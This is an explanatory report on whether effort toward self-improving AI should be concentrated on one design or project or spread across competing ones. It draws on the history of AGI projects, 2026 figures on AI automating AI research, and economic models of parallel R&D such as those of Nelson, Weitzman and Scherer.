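# One self-improving AI or many competing designs: where research effort should go

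## What would it mean to concentrate effort on one self-improving AI?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or its successor, and the improved version then does the same. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and since about 2000 some researchers have set out to build such an AI. Their people, money and computers are limited, so they have to decide between concentration, which means putting most of the effort into one attempt, and diversity, which means keeping several going at once. Both terms are vague unless someone specifies the kind of attempt, and people on each side of the debate have often not done so.

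Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. An AGI need not improve itself, and a program can improve itself in a narrow way, for instance by rewriting its own code to run faster, without being close to AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded an institute in 2000 to build a self-improving system, uses "seed AI" for an initially weak AI built to redesign itself. An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in AI ability driven by recursive self-improvement. "Singularity" here means the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and the transition that follows, though the word has had many other meanings, including a point past which prediction fails.

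The classic argument for expecting an explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument from there is short:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
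2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones again, so ability would climb quickly and leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

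The third step doesn't follow from the first two alone. If a machine can design a better machine, some growth is guaranteed, but whether that growth is explosive depends on how much each later round of improvement adds and how long it takes. Suppose the first round takes a month and raises ability by 10%. If every later round also adds 10%, and a machine's working speed rises in line with its ability, the second round takes 1/1.1 months, the third 1/1.1² months, and so on. The rounds then take 11 months in total, so ability would pass every level within a year if it didn't first hit a limit that this calculation leaves out, such as the supply of chips. But if improvements get harder to find, so that the rounds add 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, ability levels off about 21% above where it started.

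Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, breaks the self-improvement loop into links that can be checked separately. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which raises total research effort unless experiments are held up by a lack of computing power. More effort then produces more capable AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the key question is whether this loop is strong enough to accelerate over time even with computing power held fixed. If one of the links is weak, AI could take over all AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion.

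### Designs, projects and lineages

Someone who proposes to concentrate effort may have any of three choices in mind.

A design is a technical approach to building AI. A funder in the 1980s, for example, could have backed logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and a program draws inferences from them, or neural networks, which learn from examples. A project is an organisation or team with its own staff, money and computers. The American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic are two projects, and a government that wanted only one could try to merge them.

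A lineage is a chain of versions of a self-modifying program, each made from the last. Suppose a program edits its own source code and is then tested on a fixed set of programming problems. Its developers can keep only the best version so far, which produces a single lineage. Or they can also store older and lower-scoring versions and let new ones branch off from any of them, which produces many lineages. Researchers have run experiments with both approaches.

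These counts can change independently. Several projects can share one design, as they do now. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, all current frontier models (the most capable ones) use the Transformer, a neural network architecture Google researchers introduced in 2017. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, there would be one fewer project but the same number of designs. One project can also test several designs. Google DeepMind builds its main Gemini models on the Transformer, but in 2024 it also released RecurrentGemma, a small language model that drops much of the Transformer's machinery for comparing each word with the words before it and instead carries forward a running summary of fixed size. A team working on one design can also keep a hundred lineages of a self-modifying program, since copying a program takes almost no effort.

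Whether the field is diverse or uniform also depends on how finely one distinguishes between designs, so two people can disagree about it and both be right. An engineer who cares how a network handles long documents would count Gemini and RecurrentGemma as different designs, while someone who doubts that any language model will reach AGI would count them as one. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that a growing number of researchers see language models as a dead end and want new architectures.

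Evidence about one of the choices may not carry over to another. Proof that a pooled budget buys computing power more cheaply would favour fewer projects but leave open how many designs the budget should fund. When many lineages beat one in an experiment, the competing programs share the same computers and makers. A second company needs its own engineers, data centres and years of trial and error, so adding a company takes quite different resources from adding a lineage.

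### AI research by AI in late 2026

No AI yet improves itself without people. But AI now does a large and fast-growing share of the work of building the next AI, while people choose the problems and judge the results. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and writes that "we are not there yet". This report uses a broader definition, under which a partial form of self-improvement is under way.

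One of Anthropic's experiments shows the division of labour between people and AI. The company asked a group of agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with tools) to work on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

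The broadest estimate for the company's work as a whole comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records. Its Claude models investigated how far AI had taken over each kind of task, and separate Claude models graded the findings on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but Claude did none of it with full autonomy. Because Claude models did the grading, the exact percentage is less reliable than the direction, but lenient grading alone can't explain a rise from under 1% to about a quarter in six months.

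OpenAI has tracked a narrower measure, which is whether agents finish the jobs its researchers give them. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. In November, a second OpenAI post with the same title (2026) estimated that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), according to Udinmwen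 (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

A third measure is the "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

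At face value, the METR and OpenAI figures conflict. If agents finish a little under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI, their horizon there is around three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's 27. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard of 80% success and finds that horizons projected from models' general benchmark scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data show, and 41 times longer than Google's. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. METR's longest horizons come from tasks with checkable answers, whereas a researcher's everyday request may be vague or depend on things that nobody wrote down. The in-house figures, which are also rising fast, are more relevant to self-improvement because building the next model is mostly this messier sort of work.

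None of these numbers measures how much faster research goes overall, which METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic trying to find out. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with most of its most informative evidence redacted at Anthropic's request. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

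In late 2026, people still decide which AI design to back and when to give one up, so concentrating effort on a single design would be a human decision. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the company's agents write. Anthropic also finds its models weakest at choosing goals.

Most of the organisations working towards recursive self-improvement are large AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. University groups and smaller companies, such as Sakana AI in Tokyo, build self-modifying programs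 on far smaller budgets.

The debate is between two claims about how to divide research effort. The first is that spreading effort over many incompatible designs delays self-improving AI, so people and money should go to a single design. The second is that nobody knows in advance which design will work, so rival designs should compete. Both claims are about designs, but the first easily turns into a call for a single project, because pooling people and money usually means putting them in one organization.

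## Why might scattered effort delay self-improving AI?

An early form of the argument comes from psychology. Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist who had helped write some of the first AI programs, commented on the papers at a psychology symposium. He admired each paper but doubted that together they would ever add up to a science of the mind.

Newell (1972), in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether the mind handles items one at a time or in parallel. Each new phenomenon prompted many experiments, but the unanswered questions kept accumulating. For example, people who hear a different series of items in each ear find it easier to report everything from one ear and then the other than to alternate between ears. The first explanation of this finding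 was 18 years old and had led to hundreds of papers. Another had just appeared in the journal *Science*, and Newell was confident that it wouldn't settle the matter either.

Newell thought part of the trouble was that a person can do the same task by quite different methods. Unless psychologists had a model of the whole process, someone could always reopen a question by suggesting a method nobody had considered. He proposed three remedies. Researchers could write models complete enough to perform the experimental task, work together on every aspect of one complex task such as chess, or build a single program that did many different tasks. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), the last of these took up much of his later career. It led to Soar, a general problem-solving program he worked on until his death in 1992.

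Newell's complaint gives less support to concentrating AI research on one design than it first seems to. He exempted AI from it because new AI programs kept doing everything their predecessors had done and more. He also did not want everyone to join Soar. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, Newell (1992) offered Soar as an example of a unified theory and wrote that "there must be multiple attempts". He objected to research that produced only fragments, and was happy to have several rival designs as long as each tried to cover the whole mind.

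In *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Gunzelmann looked back after 25 years and found that the number of rival broad theories had grown a great deal in the 1990s and early 2000s. But they still fell well short of what Newell wanted, and researchers were increasingly using them to explain isolated phenomena, the practice he had set out to end. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) also questioned the method, arguing that Newell had not dealt with the problem of irrelevant specification: a program can't run until its programmers fix many details that the theory leaves open. When such a program matches human behaviour, the match may come from those details rather than from the theory.

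### One shared core, then one small team

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) applied the argument to self-improving AI. He held that a mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding, and that a team working alone would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and on basic tools for writing better tools. He pointed to Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had produced new ideas in fields from game-playing to chip design. Yudkowsky considered it the best existing example of a seed AI, but other programmers could not build on it because its source code wasn't available.

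Yudkowsky's remedy was a shared core called Aicore, which volunteers would develop as open-source software, with code that anyone could read, use and change. The core would supply general abilities such as pursuing goals and working out causes. Other programmers would add modules for particular subjects, such as cash-flow analysis. The first commercial use would be helping people to write and debug software, which would attract paying companies and train the AI in the skill it would need to rewrite itself. Those companies would have a reason to improve the modules, and the best improvements would go back into the core. He thought a centralised effort might be necessary only near the end, for the seed AI.

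The plan therefore called for many projects to work on one design. But Yudkowsky expected severe disagreements about how minds should work, and he worried that rival packages of modules would split the architecture into incompatible versions. The institute he proposed could not simply impose its choice, because anyone who disagreed could copy the code and start a competing version.

By April 2001 he had changed his mind. In a note at the top of the document, he wrote that the new institute did not plan to use open-source development and might not need an AI industry. Instead, a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. He explained that a better understanding of seed AI suggested the job might take fewer resources than he had thought. He kept the old plan in case the problem turned out to be harder.

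Both versions back a single design, and they differ because Yudkowsky had lowered his estimate of the total work. He supported the lower estimate by pointing to a design document, but there was no working program to check it against. Neither version produced a seed AI by his target date of 2010, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to safety research. The case for pooling the field's effort is strong if the job is far beyond any one team and weak if a small team can do it all, and in 2000 nobody knew which was true.

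### OpenCog and the field it joined

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, put the idea of a shared core into practice. His open-source project OpenCog, whose first full release was due in 2008, offered a common framework for people building AGI. It had a store of knowledge, a scheduler for choosing which mental process to run next, and a plug-in system that let different algorithms work together. Someone with a new idea about learning or perception could test it without first building the rest of a mind. Goertzel also thought that AGI was short of effort and money, as the title of his 2014 essay collection, *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*, suggests.

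OpenCog required less agreement than a single theory of mind would, since researchers could disagree about algorithms and still share the framework. But they had to accept its way of storing knowledge, and this works better for programs that reason over explicit facts than for neural networks, which spread what they have learned across millions of numerical settings.

Twelve years later, OpenCog was one of many AGI projects. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to find every active AGI project in the world for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. Their *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* lists 72 projects in 37 countries, most of them tiny.

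| Approximate full-time staff | Projects |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 30 |
| 5 to 15 | 23 |
| 15 to 30 | 13 |
| 30 to 50 | 2 |
| 50 or more | 4 |

The staff figures are rough, because the survey also judged size by funding, publications and other signs. If each project's staff numbers were at the midpoint of its band, the 53 smallest had only about 300 people in total. Some were hobbies that took up less than one person's working week. The largest had more than 100 full-time staff.

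Small projects were also fragile. Of the 45 projects in the survey's 2017 version, 12 were inactive by 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the fall in academic projects mainly to leaders who retired or moved to other work. When a five-person project loses its leader, it may also lose much of the group's knowledge. And 34 of the 72 projects had no code online for others to continue.

There were just as many designs. A cognitive architecture, such as Soar, is a plan for a whole mind, including how it stores memories and chooses actions. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) puts the total at close to several hundred. It reviews 84, of which 49 were still under development.

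These counts make the field look more scattered than it was. The architectures accumulated over four decades, and many were already inactive. Projects also shared people and ideas. The lead researcher of Sigma, another architecture, had earlier helped to lead Soar, and Goertzel ran both OpenCog and a second project that used its technology. More importantly, the survey left out most groups working on deep learning, the method used to train the large neural networks behind today's leading models. Still, the counts show that many small teams were separately trying to build whole minds, which Yudkowsky and Goertzel wanted to change.

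### How scattering could cost time

Suppose a program needs 1,000 person-years of work before it can usefully improve itself. A team of 50 that runs out of money after 15 years has put in 750 person-years and is still below the threshold. Ten such teams have put in 7,500, more than seven times what one success required, without producing a self-improving program. Scattering wastes more effort when the threshold is sharper. In practice the threshold has turned out to be gradual, and a project can benefit from its AI's help long before the AI can improve itself alone.

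Duplicated infrastructure slows research even without a threshold. Every team needs software for running experiments, tests for measuring progress and people to maintain both. If this takes 20 people out of each team of 50, ten teams have 200 people building much the same things. One shared set of tools would need only 20 and free the other 180 for research. The teams could share tools and still keep their own designs, which would give each team 48 researchers instead of 30. If research speed rose in proportion to the number of researchers, a 20-year project would then take 12.5 years.

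Incompatible parts are harder to deal with, because a component built for one design may be useless in another. A module that looks up facts by name can't read the memory of a neural network that has no separate entries to look up. Yudkowsky expected some of this trouble even inside Aicore. He thought two modules in its first version might work together only if the author of one had known about the other. This quickly becomes unmanageable, since ten modules make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. With a common standard, each author only has to make one module fit the standard. Teams can sometimes join designs that were built separately. A project called SAL, for example, combined ACT-R, a long-running model of human thinking from Carnegie Mellon University, with Leabra, a model from another university. But that takes work, and nobody is likely to do it for every pair among several hundred architectures.

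Early gains also compound. A tool that makes programmers 20% more productive is worth ten extra people to a team of 50 and a hundred to a team of 500, and the larger team can use the extra labour to build the next tool. Yudkowsky's plan relied on each stage supplying tools and users for the next. An earlier start matters even more once an AI can improve itself. If its ability doubles every year, starting four years earlier gives it 16 times the ability on any later date, as long as growth continues. The late starter still reaches any given level four years after the early one, and faster growth would widen the gap in ability without lengthening that delay. The gap and the delay both measure the same head start, so counting them as separate benefits would count it twice.

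Of these mechanisms, incompatibility is the strongest argument for a common design. Teams can share general-purpose tools under almost any arrangement, and a threshold is a reason to make at least one project large enough to cross it, even if the others pursue different designs.

### Ten teams or one

Suppose ten teams of 50 people are each working on their own design, and each team would need 20 years to finish. How long would all 500 people need if they worked together on one of the designs?

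The answer depends on how well the work divides. The returns exponent, written λ (the Greek letter lambda), measures how speed grows with effort on one design: multiplying effort by k multiplies speed by k to the power λ. Here k is 10, so the pooled team needs

20 / 10^λ years.

| λ | Increase in speed from ten times the staff | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 3.6 |
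| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 6.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 11.2 |
| 0 | none | 20.0 |

At λ = 1, doubling the staff doubles the speed. At λ = 0.5, speed grows with the square root of the staff, so a team has to be four times as large to go twice as fast. At λ = 0, adding people doesn't increase speed at all.

There are good reasons to expect a value below 1. Some steps have to wait for others. If an experiment takes three months and its result determines the next one, hiring more people won't shorten the wait. Larger teams also spend more time on coordination, and two people may unknowingly try the same idea. Fixed overhead, however, raises the value. If any team needs 20 people to maintain its tools, a team of 50 has 30 researchers and a team of 500 has 480, which is 16 times as many. If the research divided perfectly among them, the pooled team would finish in 1.25 years, as if λ were about 1.2.

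Pooling can finish a design sooner but use more labour to do it. One team of 50 working for 20 years puts in 1,000 person-years. At λ = 0.5, a pooled team made up of ten such teams finishes the same design almost 14 years sooner but puts in about 3,160 person-years. If the ten teams carry on separately, they put in 10,000 person-years and finish ten designs. So if every design would have worked and the world needed only one, pooling produces the first self-improving AI sooner and with less total labour.

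The example exaggerates that gain because it assumes that 450 people can switch to somebody else's design and be fully productive immediately. If they need two years to learn it and the project makes no progress in the meantime, the pooled team at λ = 0.5 takes 8.3 years instead of 6.3. The example also assumes that separate teams learn nothing from one another. If borrowing published ideas makes each team 50% faster, they finish in about 13 years, and pooling saves seven years rather than 14.

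### What the argument takes for granted

All of these figures assume that the chosen design works. If it can't reach self-improvement, all 500 people fail however well they divide the labour, and with ten designs of unknown merit that is a serious risk. The 2020 survey shows how hard the choice would have been. It left out most deep-learning groups, partly because there were too many to assess and partly because opinions differed on whether their work counted as AGI research. The strongest models of 2026 come from deep learning. The four largest projects in the survey were also divided, since DeepMind and OpenAI relied mainly on deep learning while Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project were trying to simulate the brain. Anyone who wanted to pool the field that year would have had to choose an approach before there was enough evidence to settle the dispute.

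Yudkowsky's plan also contains evidence against a high λ. He thought that after about a month of writing up Flare, his proposed programming language, he could hand it to any competent and creative programmer. But he doubted that a team could turn the concept of Aicore into a working design without rare specialist talent, and he expected to do much of the early work himself. Volunteers could write modules in large numbers, but only after a few people had found the right core, and adding hundreds of programmers would not have sped up that search much. So λ may be high for routine construction but low for the insights it depends on.

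People would also have to agree to combine their efforts. The 72 projects had different funders and aims, and 39 were based at least partly in private companies. Yudkowsky quoted the programmer Eric Raymond's observation that the loose culture around Linux, the open-source operating system, had attracted far more cooperation than more centralised rivals. This suggests that a central body that imposed one design might drive away some of the people it was supposed to bring together. Letting contributors pursue their own designs could avoid this, but would risk the incompatible versions that Yudkowsky feared.

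The argument also assumes that sooner is better. Yudkowsky wanted to hurry in 2000 because he believed that weapons made with nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, and he wanted a friendly superhuman AI to exist first. Someone who thinks the AI is the greater danger could accept every calculation here and still think it would be worse to get the AI 14 years sooner.

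## How many designs is it worth backing at once?

A planner with a fixed budget and several untested designs has to weigh the speed of putting everyone on one design against the risk that it fails. Economists worked on this problem around 1960 for the US Air Force, which had to decide how many competing aircraft designs to pay for.

### Test several, then choose

Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force, published an influential analysis in 1961. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through its main example, in which the air force wants a new fighter. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design (40% chance) needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor one (60%) can still become a working aircraft, but needs another $100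 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once, then finishes only one design, choosing a good one if there is one.

| Prototypes built at once | Chance that at least one is good | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| 3 | 78% | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| 4 | 87% | 96.5 | 43.9 |
| 5 | 92% | 103.9 | 42.3 |

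The second prototype costs $10 million but cuts the chance of having only poor designs from 60% to 36%. Because a poor design costs $50 million more to finish, the second prototype saves $12 million on average, which makes building two cheaper and faster than building one. The third saves only $7.2 million, less than it costs, but it also saves 4.3 months. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost the air force $1 million, which makes three the best number of prototypes.

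Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper plan, which is to build one prototype at a time and stop at the first good one. With at most three attempts, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, lower than in any row of the table, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. This plan beats all the parallel ones if a month's delay costs less than about $510,000. Uncertainty is the reason to try more than one design here, but trying them at the same time is worthwhile only because delay costs money.

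In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), Nelson advised running projects in parallel during the early, cheaper stages of development, rather than taking every design to completion. He thought the case for this was clearest when the air force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system. If a prototype in the example cost $30 million, a second one would no longer be worth building, even if each month of delay cost $1 million.

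### Ten uncertain designs

Take the ten teams of 50 people again, each of which needs 20 years to finish its own design. Suppose now that each design has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, and that nobody can tell whether a design works until it is complete. If all ten teams carry on separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%,

but nobody has a working AI before year 20. Alternatively, all 500 people could finish one design and, if it fails, move on to the next. The time each attempt takes depends on λ, the exponent that relates speed to staff.

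| Arrangement | Years per design | Chance of success by year 10 | Chance of success by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate teams | 20.0 | 0% | 89% |
| One design at a time, λ = 1 | 2.0 | 67% | 89% |
| One design at a time, λ = 0.75 | 3.6 | 36% | 67% |
| One design at a time, λ = 0.5 | 6.3 | 20% | 49% |
| One design at a time, λ = 0.25 | 11.2 | 0% | 20% |

At λ = 1, the pooled staff can try all ten designs in the same 20 years, with a 20% chance of success after two years and 59% after eight. Because they can stop as soon as a design works, they try about 4.5 designs on average and use less than half the labour of the separate teams. Uncertainty about which design will work therefore doesn't by itself justify parallel research. At λ = 0.5, the pooled staff finish only three designs by year 20, and separate teams have a much better chance of success by then.

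A deadline can favour either arrangement, depending on when it falls. If the AI has to exist by year 20 and λ is 0.5, separate teams have an 89% chance of success, compared with 49% for the pooled staff. If the deadline is year 19, the separate teams will not have finished any designs, while the pooled staff will have just completed their third and will still have a 49% chance.

The planner can also back some number between one and ten. When λ is below 1, the way to finish the most designs by a deadline of T years is to start them all at once and give each just enough staff to finish in time. The number that can finish is

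n = 10 × (T/20)^(1/λ), rounded down.

With a 15-year deadline and λ = 0.5, the planner should back five designs with 100 people each. They finish after 14.1 years, with a 67% chance that at least one works. With a 10-year deadline, the planner should back two designs with 250 people each, which gives a 36% chance that at least one works. The planner should back fewer designs when the deadline is tighter because each design needs a larger team to finish in time.

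Early information that takes little work to get helps far more than any of these adjustments. Suppose a 50-person team can find out in two years whether its design can succeed. The planner lets all ten teams run for two years and then moves all 500 people to a design that passed. At λ = 0.5, they finish the remaining 18 years of work in 5.7 years, so there is an 89% chance of success by year 7.7. This is Nelson's strategy, and it works only if the early results predict the final ones. If they didn't predict them at all, the planner would be choosing at random and would have a 20% chance of success, more than a year later than if everyone had joined one design at the start. An early trial would also wrongly eliminate a design that works only on a large scale.

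Parallel and one-at-a-time research can be combined in other ways. In 1966, Scherer looked for the cheapest way to reach a 95% chance of success within six periods when each approach had a 5% chance of working. He found that it was best to try 6 approaches in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping at the first success. Starting small means that an early success can make the later, larger rounds unnecessary. In 2011, he gave each approach a 1% chance and found that spreading trials over two periods was substantially more profitable than running them all at once, while a third or fourth period added little. He also assumed that researchers learned nothing from failures. If they do learn, there is more reason to wait for one result before starting the next attempt. The case for parallel research is stronger if teams working at the same time help each other.

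### Which design to try first

A planner who tries designs one after another has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, proved a rule for doing this. He described each option as a closed box that costs c to open and reveals a reward x. The searcher can stop at any time but keeps only the best reward found.

Each box has a reservation price, z. This is the guaranteed reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If interest and waiting time don't matter, z is the number for which

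c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where E means the average over everything the box might contain. In words, the cost of opening the box equals the average amount by which its contents beat z, counting zero when they don't. The searcher should open the box with the highest z first and stop once the best reward found is above the z of every closed box. For a design that yields R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the formula becomes

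z = R − c/p.

Suppose a working AI is worth 100, in the same units as the costs. Design A costs 20 to test and has a 50% chance of working, so its z is 100 − 20/0.5 = 60. Design B costs 5 and has a 20% chance, so its z is 100 − 5/0.2 = 75. The planner should try B first, although A is more likely to work. Starting with B gives an average net gain of 39, compared with 37.5 for starting with A. When every design has the same prize, the rule means first trying the one with the highest chance of success per dollar.

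If the prizes differ, the rule can favour a long shot even when it costs more. In Weitzman's example, one technology costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal odds. The other costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. The first is cheaper and has a better average and a better worst case. But ignoring interest, its reservation price is 70 and the long shot's is 140. Starting with the long shot is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with the safer technology. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains that someone who developed the safer technology first would go on to develop the other whatever the first saved. Starting with the long shot gives a one-in-five chance of avoiding the cost of the safer technology.

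A planner who could back only one of the two should still choose the safer technology, which is worth 62.5 alone, compared with 28 for the long shot. The best design to test first may therefore differ from the best one to back alone.

Weitzman acknowledged that many of his assumptions were unrealistic, but he still thought that any good plan should include something like his rule. He assumed that the searcher opens one box at a time, can't abandon a project halfway and faces no deadline, and that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. The last assumption is probably the least realistic for AI, since many designs rely on the same ideas.

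### When the designs share a flaw

The 89% figure depends on the ten designs succeeding or failing independently. Suppose instead that all ten rely on one assumption about how intelligence works, and that it has a 50% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, every design fails. If it is right, each has a 40% chance of working. Any single design still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the ten works is now

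0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) = 50%.

The first three designs already bring the chance to 39%, and the other seven add only about 11 percentage points. This greatly weakens the argument for separate teams. With independent designs and λ = 0.5, separate teams led the pooled staff by 40 points at year 20, but the shared assumption reduces that lead to about 11 points.

An unrelated design can be worth backing even if it looks less likely to work. With nine related designs already running, a tenth from the same family raises the chance of success by about 0.2 points, while an unrelated design with only a 10% chance of working raises it by 5 points. A planner who counts designs without checking what they have in common could spend a lot on diversity and get little benefit. Today's leading models could share a flaw because they all use the Transformer. Scherer mentions a similar problem in organizations that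 run many trials but favor the same broad technical approach, so the trials keep finding the same things.

A planner also has a reason to try related designs one at a time, because one failure is evidence about the rest. In the example, after three failures the probability that the shared assumption is wrong rises from 50% to 82%, and the chance that the next design works falls from 20% to 7%. The planner could then move to another family, but would already have spent the money if they had started all ten designs together. Weitzman thought it would often be worthwhile to begin with an option closely related to many others, since trying it reveals something about all of them, but he found a simple rule for this only in the most elementary cases.

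### Contests between programmers

The calculations also assume that a team works equally hard however many rivals it has. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) tested this in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, using data from TopCoder, a company that ran regular programming competitions. Competitors had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their programs for correctness and speed. TopCoder divided the entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed mainly against others in the same room. Every room in a division received the same problems, so Boudreau and colleagues could compare how people did against different numbers of rivals.

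The data covered 645 problems and 9,661 contests, each contest being one problem in one room. Almost all rooms had between 15 and 20 competitors. The number varied mostly because entrants didn't divide evenly into rooms and some who signed up never appeared, neither of which had much to do with the problem. The analysis also adjusted for competitors' skill ratings in each room.

Each extra competitor lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283. The best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. With more rivals, each person is less likely to win and so makes less effort, but more attempts also raise the chance that one turns out exceptionally well.

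The balance depended on the kind of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single field, such as simple mathematics, and could usually be solved by a standard method. In one, competitors had to calculate how many overlapping playing cards could go into a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. The other problems combined several fields. In one of those, competitors had to calculate the probability that a basketball team would score against defenders, which required geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 produced a correct program.

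| Effect of one extra competitor (points) | Single-field problems | Multi-field problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best score | −5.5 | +2.2 |

On the problems with standard methods, extra competitors made even the best result worse. On the less predictable problems, they lowered the average result but raised the best one. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant. The 2.2-point gain in the best result is less certain, because it is the sum of two estimates with standard errors of 2.4 and 3.1.

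The multi-field contests are the better comparison for research on self-improving AI, because the best result matters more than the average and the problem has no standard method. But they don't show that a planner should split a budget into more teams. Each extra programmer added labour to the contest, whereas an extra team in the earlier example takes people from the other teams. The study also compared 15 rivals with 20, rather than one with ten, and measured 75 minutes of effort by individuals rather than decades of work by organisations. With more rivals, average scores fell by about as much in contests without prize money, where people still competed for rankings and reputation. Researchers compete for reputation too, so paying every team regardless of its result might not prevent the loss of effort.

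### Several routes to an atomic bomb

People sometimes cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as a model for a national AI project. It concentrated money and authority in one organisation but backed several designs. Its hardest industrial task was making enough material for a nuclear explosion. Engineers could either separate the rare isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium or make a new element, plutonium, in a reactor.

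By May 1942, James Conant, the chemist who advised the government on the programme, had four serious candidates. As Hershberg recounts in *Conant & the Bomb*, three were ways of separating uranium: gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the centrifuge. The fourth was plutonium. Conant could back all four at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, or choose one and risk having no bomb at all. (Scherer counts five routes, each expected to cost about $100 million, probably because he treats two types of plutonium reactor separately.)

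The programme's leaders could not agree on a favourite. Conant believed that German scientists might be as much as a year ahead and that a three-month delay could be fatal. He also worried that scientists whose method was rejected might complain in public. He recommended continuing with all four methods, and President Roosevelt approved the plan on 17 June, asking only whether the money was available.

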